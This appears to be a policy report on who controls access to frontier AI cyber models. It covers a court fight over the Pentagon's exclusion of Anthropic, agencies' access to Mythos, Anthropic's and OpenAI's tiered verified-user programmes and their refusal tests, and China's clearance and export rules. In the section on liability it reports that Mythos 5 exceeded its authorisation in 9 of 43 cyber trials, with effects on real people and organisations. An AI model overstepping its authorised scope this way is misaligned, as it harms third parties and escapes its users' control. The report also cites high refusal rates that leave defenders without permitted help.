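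Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. Anthropic changes how Claude works when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and the judges considered that enough. They accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile intent, but said FASCSA's broader wording did not require it.

The majority thought the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. Claude had refused some tasks from government users, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Katsas wrote that a defence system supported by Claude might therefore "fail to engage" when the military needed it, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

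This argument is better than the one about a remote off switch, because developers do train models to refuse requests and no test can cover every situation that might arise in battle. But there is little evidence that this had happened. Lin's ruling describes one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem.

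The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no less intrusive option. In its view, he could break with Anthropic outright rather than slowly review every system that used Claude. The judges thought that ending the contract in the ordinary way for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much, and the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

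In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under a broader reading, a contractor that insists in good faith on lawful restrictions must give in to the secretary or risk being branded a threat to national security.

The practical consequences favour her reading. National Law Review points out that, under the majority's approach, a software company could be a supply chain risk because it can cut off a customer who does not pay. Nearly every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, including requests for the kinds of hacking help that the government itself wants public models to refuse. If that alone counts as manipulation, the definition covers almost every developer, and the secretary in effect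 decides which ones to exclude. The secretary must still find the exclusion necessary for national security, but the majority gave Hegseth wide latitude on that finding too.

The two courts' readings of the statutes can both be right because the statutes are worded differently, but their findings about motive conflict. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and the exclusion, because the Pentagon had tolerated that advocacy for years and acted only when the contract talks failed. The timing of Hegseth's threat supports this finding, since he tied the designation to the "all lawful uses" clause two days before Amodei publicly refused. Michael's memo is evidence against it, as is the government's later statement in the California case that it feared sabotage regardless of the contract terms. If that fear was the reason, signing the clause would not have prevented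 the designation. Most likely, the refusal prompted the punishment and the publicity made it harsher.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who backed the request (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The administration opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

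Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says such petitions are unlikely to succeed, but that the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve the odds. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Anthropic's victory in California does not change this, because the FASCSA exclusion is enough on its own.

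### The NSA and the civilian agencies

Other agencies had at first obeyed Trump's order. The personnel office blocked Claude on the day of his post, and in early March leaders at Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, told staff to block Anthropic's tools for all the department's users. Lin's suspension took effect on 2 April, five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. With the suspension in force and the FASCSA exclusion covering only the Pentagon and its contractors, neither Trump's order nor Hegseth's designations legally prevented a civilian agency from using the new model.

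The White House soon wanted agencies to have Mythos. The administration was seeking wider access to the model when Amodei met White House officials on 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Lin's August ruling cites news reports from around that time that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, was preparing protocols for using the model, and that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic weeks earlier.

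The NSA's use is harder to explain, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and the FASCSA exclusion still covered the Pentagon's systems. The 180-day period for removing Anthropic's products ran until about 1 September, but that is an odd basis for installing a new model. It is not clear from the reports what authority the NSA relied on. Anthropic's lawyers could fairly question how dangerous the company was when the government's own experts in network attacks wanted its best model. But the D.C. Circuit's majority was not persuaded by the government's continued work with Anthropic, which it considered limited.

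The White House had earlier considered an executive action to remove Anthropic from government altogether, so the one it was drafting in late April was a reversal. Axios reported that no draft guidance was final and that agencies were already testing Mythos alongside other companies' cyber models. Hegseth remained hostile, telling Congress on 30 April that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar, said agencies seek exceptions in such cases because they do not want to be bound by the Pentagon's failed negotiation.

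The guidance was slow to reach agencies. On 10 June, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agency technology leaders had no clear direction on how to get the model or use it on their networks. A week later, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA had received full access about a week before and was still waiting for clear guidance.

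| Date | Agency | Access to Anthropic's models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Pentagon | Began using Claude Gov | Court record |
| 27 February to early March 2026 | Treasury, State, Homeland Security and other civilian agencies | Cut off Claude or began to | Court record |
| 5 March | Pentagon | Ordered removal within 180 days | Court record |
| 2 April | Civilian agencies | Free to use Claude again, with no duty to do so | Court record |
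| About mid-April | NSA and NASA | Began deploying Mythos Preview | News reports cited by the court |
| Late April | Several agencies, not named | Testing Mythos Preview | News report |
| About 10 June | CISA | Full access to Mythos Preview | Unnamed sources |
| 26 June | Agencies on the Commerce Department's list | Could receive Mythos 5 after the licence order | News report |

### Why did CISA wait until June?

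CISA's duty to defend civilian networks gave it one of the strongest claims in government to the model, but it got full access about nine weeks after Anthropic's first private partners and about eight weeks after the NSA was reported to be deploying it. CISA may have had narrower access earlier.

The least likely explanation is that CISA was deliberately denied the model. The White House was seeking wider access in April, and Trump's order of 2 June made CISA one of the agencies responsible for setting up the review of frontier models. It would have been strange to give CISA that job while planning to deny it access to the model that had prompted much of the concern.

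The Pentagon dispute probably did play a part. Homeland Security had blocked Anthropic's tools in March. Lin suspended the order behind that decision but did not require anyone to lift the block, and the government was appealing. An official who installed Mythos in April would have done so after the president had called Anthropic "radical left" and told every agency to abandon it. The news on 8 April that the D.C. Circuit had left the Pentagon's exclusion in place may also have confused agencies that the exclusion did not cover.

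The two June reports most directly suggest delay, although both relied on unnamed people and came from the same small group of reporters. The missing guidance did not make access impossible, since CISA got full access without it. The NSA also moved quickly under a stricter ban. It may have had an easier start because intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, so some contracts and security approvals were probably in place.

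On this evidence, CISA was late mainly because nobody gave civilian agencies clear instructions, and the dispute made officials more reluctant to act without them. Even if nobody intended the delay, it meant that CISA got full use of Mythos Preview only at about the time Anthropic released its successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June. The OMB could have removed much of the uncertainty in April with a short memo stating that the Pentagon's exclusion did not bind other agencies and naming an official to handle requests.

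## Verified-user programmes: developers and cloud providers as gatekeepers

Since October 2026, government security teams that want Anthropic's models with fewer cyber restrictions have applied through the same web portal as banks and freelance researchers. Anthropic decides most of these applications alone. OpenAI runs a similar programme, and cloud providers deliver the models to many of the users the developers approve. Access therefore depends mostly on private contracts, even for public bodies.

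### How Anthropic sorts its applicants

Anthropic's public models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, block most cyber work, though nobody needs approval to review code or patch known flaws. Verified users get the same models with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October that the programme would have three tiers, each with access to a Mythos model. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, only Project Glasswing had offered direct access to Mythos until then, while an older verification scheme relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet.

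The terms below come from the December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
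| Maximum number of users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Who reviews the application | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and the US government |

Anthropic first checks the applicant's identity. An individual needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must apply through one of its administrators and give its legal name, address and registration number. The applicant then describes its security work and declares that it has certain protections in place.

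For Defense Access, those protections are multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to sign in, and replacing API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model, so anyone who copies the key can use the model too. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access users must stop using these keys and adopt a sign-in method that a fake login page cannot defeat. These rules make it harder for an outsider to use an approved user's access.

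Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission. Their employer must run background checks on them, have them work on devices it controls, and prove that it does this kind of work. A testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A company's in-house team needs evidence of an established security programme, along with certified testers, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic can look up an accreditation in a public registry, and its software can enforce the ban on API keys, but it relies on the applicant's word for the background checks.

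For Specialized Access, an organisation must show it is authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight software or transfers between banks. It must also explain what Red Team Access prevents it from doing. Operating a power grid is not enough. The US government joins the review at this stage, but the help page does not name the agency, describe what it examines or say whether it can veto an applicant.

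Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without going through this review for the models they already use, according to Help Net Security. A security company that Anthropic picked in April can therefore have the fewest restrictions, while a competitor has to apply first.

Participants must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can remain so. Anthropic also plans a service called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organisations store the data on cloud systems they control.

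### The test with Opus 5.5

Anthropic tested the tiers with CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 multi-stage cyber operations. Opus 5.5 tried each operation five times under each set of safeguards.

| Safeguards | Trials blocked | Trials that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat reported that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards. That is almost the same as 34 out of 50, or 68%. The model was the same throughout, so the difference in results comes from the tier. A customer who moves from Defense to Red Team Access gets far more help with an attack.

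The Defense Access result was four successes in 50 trials, or 8%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. All four successes might also have come from one easy operation. An attacker can try more than once, and at 8% per attempt, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 57% of the time. Each blocked attempt can leave a record, however, so the risk from repeated attempts depends heavily on whether Anthropic notices a user who keeps getting blocked.

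The results also raise doubts about involving the government only at Specialized Access, where it helps choose who may do work such as testing a power grid. Anthropic alone approves users for Red Team Access, which allows authorised attacks on ordinary companies, and the largest jump in success is between Defense and Red Team Access. Red Team users already did as well as the model does without safeguards, so Specialized Access could add almost nothing on this test. Red Team Access does still block some dangerous work, including deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems, but the ten operations did not trigger those blocks.

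Anthropic built the safeguards and ran the test itself. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* points out that this was not an independent audit and that the results do not guarantee any success rate against real systems. The test also did not measure whether Anthropic verifies the right people. An impostor who got into a Red Team organisation would have the same capabilities as its honest staff. To measure that risk, someone would have to submit applications with false documents and count how many Anthropic approved.

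The test also did not measure the burden on defenders. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from doing permitted work, but does not say how often. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI introduced tiered access earlier. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). They could use it to hunt for bugs and study malicious software, but not for tasks such as stealing passwords. In August OpenAI set up two levels within Daybreak, its cybersecurity suite. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained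 for security work, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

A separate filter can block a request to a hosted model, or the model itself can refuse because its developer trained it to. At launch, Daybreak Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the trained refusals in place. OpenAI measured the effect on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model available under Red, completed 95.0%.

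OpenAI also ran this test itself, and it measured how often the models responded, not how often the resulting attacks would work. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits but did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. For some tasks, then, Red gives users a model that refuses less but is no more skilled.

OpenAI tightened the rules for GPT-6 Astra, the model it feared might have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to an OpenAI help page, Daybreak Blue still reduces refusals on older models but normally has no effect on Astra. Blue users get a less restricted Astra only if OpenAI has approved their organisation for Red. With GPT-6.2 Astra, they must also have Red switched on for the request. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval in addition to Red.

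These rules give independent researchers little access. In August OpenAI said that approved individuals could use both levels. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, although some may have Red as an exception. A researcher who passes OpenAI's checks therefore normally gets Astra with the same safeguards as any other subscriber. One of OpenAI's approval criteria is the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large company can demonstrate more easily than someone working alone.

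OpenAI has used the same method in biology. In April it announced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, and restricted access because of biosecurity concerns, R&D World reported. Approval in one field does not automatically extend to another. For example, Anthropic's biology safeguards still apply to everyone in its cyber tiers. Legitimate users may also be harder to verify in biology. A security tester can prove that a company has authorised an attack on its network, but a scientist with a general question about a virus may have no comparable document.

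### The cloud provider as a second gatekeeper

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was one of the companies that delivered Mythos Preview to Glasswing's members. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced the service on the programme's first day. Under Anthropic's current programme, a cloud customer links its account to Anthropic's portal to prove that it controls the account. If Anthropic approves the customer, Mythos becomes available through the cloud about five business days later. Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out AI models, also offers OpenAI's Daybreak models, so AWS helps carry out the access decisions of two rival developers.

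Misuse can be harder to spot when customers reach a model through a cloud provider. Anthropic's programme requires by default that people review automated warnings of misuse, but Amazon Bedrock does not yet allow this. For now, the only Bedrock customers Anthropic accepts are those it has exempted from data retention. This keeps the programme's rules consistent, but it also means that Anthropic does not keep these customers' data for monitoring. Google's cloud is stricter, requiring customers of its Agent Platform to agree to share data with Anthropic.

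On 30 November Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available in AWS GovCloud, a region of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), GovCloud is the first region where approved customers can use Mythos on data covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which restrict exports of weapons and related technical information. The offer is for security teams in the American public sector. 凤凰网's *Anthropic网安模型首次进入美政府云，早期计划发现至少12.9万个漏洞* (2026) reports that they get access only if they pass Anthropic's verification and meet further eligibility conditions.

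As in Glasswing, a team also needs staff to act on the results, and unwire.hk notes that Anthropic expects confirming them to become a bottleneck. Booz Allen, a large government contractor that took part in Glasswing, says one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight live systems in 12 days, work it would have expected to take a larger team several months. This is the contractor's own account of its success, and it doesn't cover the repairs.

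The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, which extends to contractors' work for the Pentagon, also limits who can benefit from GovCloud. Much of the information that ITAR protects comes from military projects, so some organisations that handle it may pass Anthropic's verification but still be unable to use Mythos where they need it most.

### Who answers for misuse?

The contracts place much of the responsibility on the customer. AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* says that use of the model is subject to the customer's agreement with AWS, AWS's service terms and a separate licence for the model. OpenAI holds Daybreak users responsible for staying within their approved scope. A security firm that wants to use Anthropic's programme for its clients must name a company officer who signs off on the service. These terms give AWS and the developers grounds to cut off a customer who breaks them. The terms alone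 cannot settle what an outside victim could claim from the customer, the developer or the cloud provider, because the victim never agreed to them.

A model can also exceed its instructions when the user is honest. According to 凤凰网, AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its authorisation in 9 of 43 cyber trials, with effects on real people and organisations. If an agency tested its own network through GovCloud and the model attacked a neighbouring company, checking the agency's identity beforehand would not have prevented the attack. Each party could also blame another, because the agency had permission for the test, Anthropic trained the model and Amazon supplied the service.

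### Should developers decide?

A developer knows its own model and can close an account without first going to court. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its limit on Red Team or Specialized users automatically loses special access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Developers can also handle routine applications faster than a government office that has to examine each one. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days, whereas the Commerce Department took two weeks in June to approve its first list of institutions for Mythos 5.

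Private programmes can also admit people whom no government list would name. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked one morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. This happened under the older, simpler programme, and one success is weak evidence of how small applicants generally fare. Anthropic offers small testing firms without a recognised credential another route to Red Team Access. They need a business registration at least a year old, evidence of recent work and at least two certified testers, so a new one-person firm would not qualify that way.

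The main objection is that the gatekeepers also sell access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that selective access lets developers limit misuse while making money from their strongest models. Approval has become something to advertise, and Lagonsin's *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (2026) treated the security company's acceptance into Anthropic's programme as news. Approved companies also help the developers advertise. OpenAI's August announcement includes praise from SpecterOps, and Anthropic's GovCloud announcement includes praise from Booz Allen.

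Developers also compete with some of the firms they vet. Anthropic sells its code-scanning tool as Claude Security, and OpenAI sells Daybreak. A security firm that wants to serve its own clients through Anthropic's programme needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic does not yet accept products whose customers can prompt the model directly. Anthropic gave a good safety reason for this in August, arguing that someone who receives only a finished patch cannot steer the model towards an attack. But the same rule lets Anthropic decide what its competitors can build. OpenAI says that buying its services does not guarantee access to Daybreak, but this does not show whether large customers get better treatment.

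Figures on refusals would help answer that, but neither company's help page gives any. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons an organisation might not get access, including doubts about its identity, a main business other than cyber defence, and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The December version leaves out this list but explains in much more detail what evidence applicants should provide.

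An applicant whom Anthropic refuses can apply again after seven days and keeps any lower tier it has already been granted. Reapplying helps if the problem was a missing certificate, but much less if Anthropic misjudged the applicant, because neither developer's help page describes an appeal to anyone not involved in the original decision. Anthropic also reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

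Public bodies face the same problem. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reports that Teresa Carlson, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, told a cybersecurity conference that some organisations were "not yet prepared to have the full capabilities". She may well be right, since a badly secured agency could leak its access. But her remark leaves open who decides when an agency and its supplier disagree about whether the agency is ready.

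Government involvement makes a refusal of Specialized Access even harder to contest. If officials object to an applicant, Anthropic still issues the refusal, and the applicant may not learn of the government's role. The White House's list of trusted partners creates the same difficulty. After the June shutdown, Anthropic also has little incentive to overrule officials for one customer.

Anthropic and OpenAI could fix part of this without revealing anything useful to attackers. They could publish the number of applications and refusals for each tier, broken down by applicant size, and tell refused applicants whether a government agency had objected. An outside reviewer with access to the confidential evidence could then hear complaints, and the developers could still suspend a dangerous account immediately.

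## China: approval before a generative AI service may reach the public

Since August 2023, companies have generally needed clearance from the Chinese government before offering a generative AI service to the public. More than a thousand services had completed the process by the end of October 2026. The main rules are published, unlike the White House's framework for frontier models. The process controls who may offer these services but puts few limits on who may use them.

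### Which services need clearance

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and six other central government bodies issued the rules on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The official text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), is usually translated as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. It covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China.

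Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank can therefore give its staff a chatbot without clearance, but it needs clearance to offer the same chatbot to customers in its app.

Under the Measures, providers must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the CAC if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning it could sway opinion or move people to act together. According to the law firm Han Kun (2023), the algorithm filing applies both to the company that offers a service and to the company that supplies its technology. The CAC's list of cleared services now includes AI functions that run on a phone, even though the quoted phrase sounds as if it were meant for social media.

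### From application to filing number

The regulators run two procedures. A company *files* a service when it runs its own model, and *registers* an application when it only calls a model that has already completed filing. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a legal guide for companies, sorts the common cases roughly as follows.

| What the company does | What it usually needs |
|---|---|
| Lets its employees use a model internally | Neither procedure |
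| Offers the public an app that calls a filed model | Registration |
| Adds its own prompts or a searchable document library to a filed model | Registration |
| Runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers for the public | Filing |
| Trains a model, or retrains a filed one so heavily that it controls a separate model | Filing |

Retraining is the hardest case to classify, because the public rules set no threshold for how much retraining a company can do before it needs a filing rather than a registration. The guide suggests looking at whether the model's weights and abilities have changed and whether the company now controls the model independently.

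A company applies through its local cyberspace office. That office handles registrations, while filings are completed at the national CAC. Once a service is live, its provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets out the detailed test in *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024). The applicant, or a firm it hires, assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which include incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

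Two smaller question sets, of at least 500 each, test whether the model refuses at the right times. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and culture. In random samples of at least 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% from the first and no more than 5% from the second. With a sample of exactly 300 from the first set, it can wrongly answer up to 15 questions and still pass. The limit on the second set stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse anything sensitive.

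This document is not legally binding, but officials refer to it when judging a service's safety, according to 贾's *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*. A national standard on the same subject, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and puts its assessment methods in an annex for reference. CSET's translators of *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

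Companies in Beijing had filed 216 models by February 2026, and officials there said they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Apple may have waited much longer. etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026) reports that Apple Intelligence functions completed filing on 8 July 2026, but the filing number contains what looks like a date, 16 June 2025. If that is when Apple applied, the filing took almost 13 months.

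### The register and its enforcement

By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to CAC figures in ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Ten months earlier, there were 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations more than doubled in those ten months, which suggests that much of the growth comes from companies building on other companies' models.

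These figures count only successful applications. The CAC does not include in its regular notices how many applications it refused or how many applicants gave up, so outsiders cannot calculate an approval rate. It also leaves out test scores, which would show whether a service passed easily or after officials had asked for changes.

Enforcement has become more visible. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign with missing filings and registrations among its first targets. The campaign's first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). But that total covers several kinds of violation, and the published summary does not give the number of products that lacked clearance.

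Individual cases mostly concern content. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that in June 2025 Shanghai's regulator summoned the operators of chat apps, including Zhumengdao, because their virtual characters had produced vulgar material. The same regulator had 15 large platforms search for unfiled AI products and unauthorised cloning of faces and voices, among other violations. By that month the platforms had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents.

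The cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security inspected services that had already completed filing or registration, and said that clearance does not prove a service is safe. Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* reports that more than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data. The bureau also found that many companies still thought a model's filing covered the products they built on it.

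### Are dangerous capabilities part of the test?

Article 4 of the Measures prohibits services from generating content that, among other things, incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image, promotes terrorism or spreads false information. The test questions focus on the same kinds of content. In its document, TC260 also asks providers to watch for the risk that people will use models to write malicious software or make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for either. A model that could break into a well-defended network might therefore pass if it handled the prohibited content correctly.

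The police inspectors made the related criticism that most operators focused on making the model "say fewer wrong things" and had no verifiable control over how its output was used. Some services did not properly check who was connecting, set different permission levels for users or limit how often they could send requests, and criminals could use such services in cyberattacks. The bureau advised companies to detect high-risk requests and check the purpose of sensitive ones. Anthropic and OpenAI already try to do this through their verified-user programmes, but in China it is still police advice, not a condition of clearance.

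China's clearest rule based on cyber capability is a draft export control. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The ban would cover AI that writes malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if the AI meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI tools that find software vulnerabilities would require a licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

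The proposal would also ban the export of certain methods for genetically modifying pathogens or giving them new abilities, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). It does not cover AI models that could help a user design a pathogen.

None of these entries would stop a Chinese company from using the technology at home. The commerce ministry says it is concerned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could obtain these tools, but an export rule would not restrict a criminal group already in China. The government may also give developers private instructions about cyber capabilities, but outsiders could not verify this.

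The ministry also drew the line between access and export very differently than the US Commerce Department did in June. According to etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026), the ministry said that handing over a restricted model's weights would count as export, but letting foreigners use the model through an app, a website or an API would not. A Chinese developer could therefore keep serving foreign users without checking their nationality, which Anthropic had been unable to do under the American order.

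### Open-weight releases

The Interim Measures place obligations on whoever offers a service to the public. Their definition of a provider includes a company that offers an API but does not mention one that only publishes weights. If a developer uploads a model and a second company runs it for the public, the second company clearly needs clearance. Someone who downloads the model for private use does not need clearance, however capable the model is.

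The export draft would apply directly to the developer, requiring a licence to export the weights and other core technology of any large model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reported that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold, while four had reached the parameter threshold. One of the four, Kimi K3, had also completed AISI's simulated attack.

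The ministry promised that models already in the public domain would fall outside the controls and that new open releases would get an "automatic licence", which it described as little more than reporting the export before it goes ahead. Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the central question is whether this will be just extra paperwork or a new way to control open models. Even if officials always grant the licence, they learn about each release in advance, and they could later stop granting it automatically.

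Comments on the draft were due by 15 November, but a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies has applied since 16 October. A week after the announcement, state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. These cases show that the procedure need not stop a release, but not whether officials asked for changes beforehand or whether another developer quietly held a model back. The government is not publicly known to have refused an open-weight release because of the model's cyber or biological capability.

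### OpenClaw and the state's own offices

The Interim Measures exempt ministries and state banks that use AI only internally, so the government restricts their staff in other ways. In March 2026 government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, warned employees not to install OpenClaw on office devices. OpenClaw is an open-source agent, software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026), some staff had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reported that others could not install it even on personal phones that used their employer's network.

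These details come from unnamed sources, and the notices are not public. Reuters had two sources of its own for the warnings, which makes the main claim fairly secure. It is less clear how many employers imposed a strict ban and how many only advised caution.

The industry ministry's vulnerability database also published security guidelines for OpenClaw, and the central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. These measures were more about protecting office networks than keeping a powerful tool from certain agencies. An agent that can read files and operate other programs can leak data or cause damage by mistake, even when the employee using it is honest. Officials were not united against OpenClaw, since several local governments had promoted it the month before.

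### Which firms may buy Nvidia's chips

The government also influences who can develop powerful models by deciding which companies may import advanced chips. In January 2026 it approved purchases of more than 400,000 Nvidia H200 chips by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, while other companies waited, according to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*. The conditions on the approvals were still being settled, and one source said they were so restrictive that customers had not placed orders.

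By July officials were telling companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent received 10,000 each, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026). Those 20,000 chips were at most 5% of the number reportedly approved in January.

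Officials granted import licences for the deliveries case by case. American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. A company with data centres abroad could therefore use far more chips than one operating only in China.

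Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training models while still pursuing self-sufficiency. The government had also discussed making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips before they could import foreign ones. These are mainly industrial policy aims, and nothing in the reports suggests that officials judged whether a buyer could be trusted with a dangerous model.

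By choosing which companies may import H200 chips, officials still affect who can build a generative AI service. A start-up that gets no H200s can file a chatbot under the same published rules as ByteDance, but it may have to train its model on weaker chips or rent computing power from a company that officials favoured. The import criteria are not public, and almost everything known about the allocations comes from anonymous sources, so a company without chips can't easily tell whether it was refused on its merits or is still waiting for a decision.

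## Encryption software and open-weight models: control over what can be copied

The US government can use a licence order to make a developer switch off a hosted model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. It had a similar problem in the 1990s with strong encryption, software that scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government restricted exports of this software for most of the decade and gave up most of that control in 2000.

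### How an export rule weakened software at home

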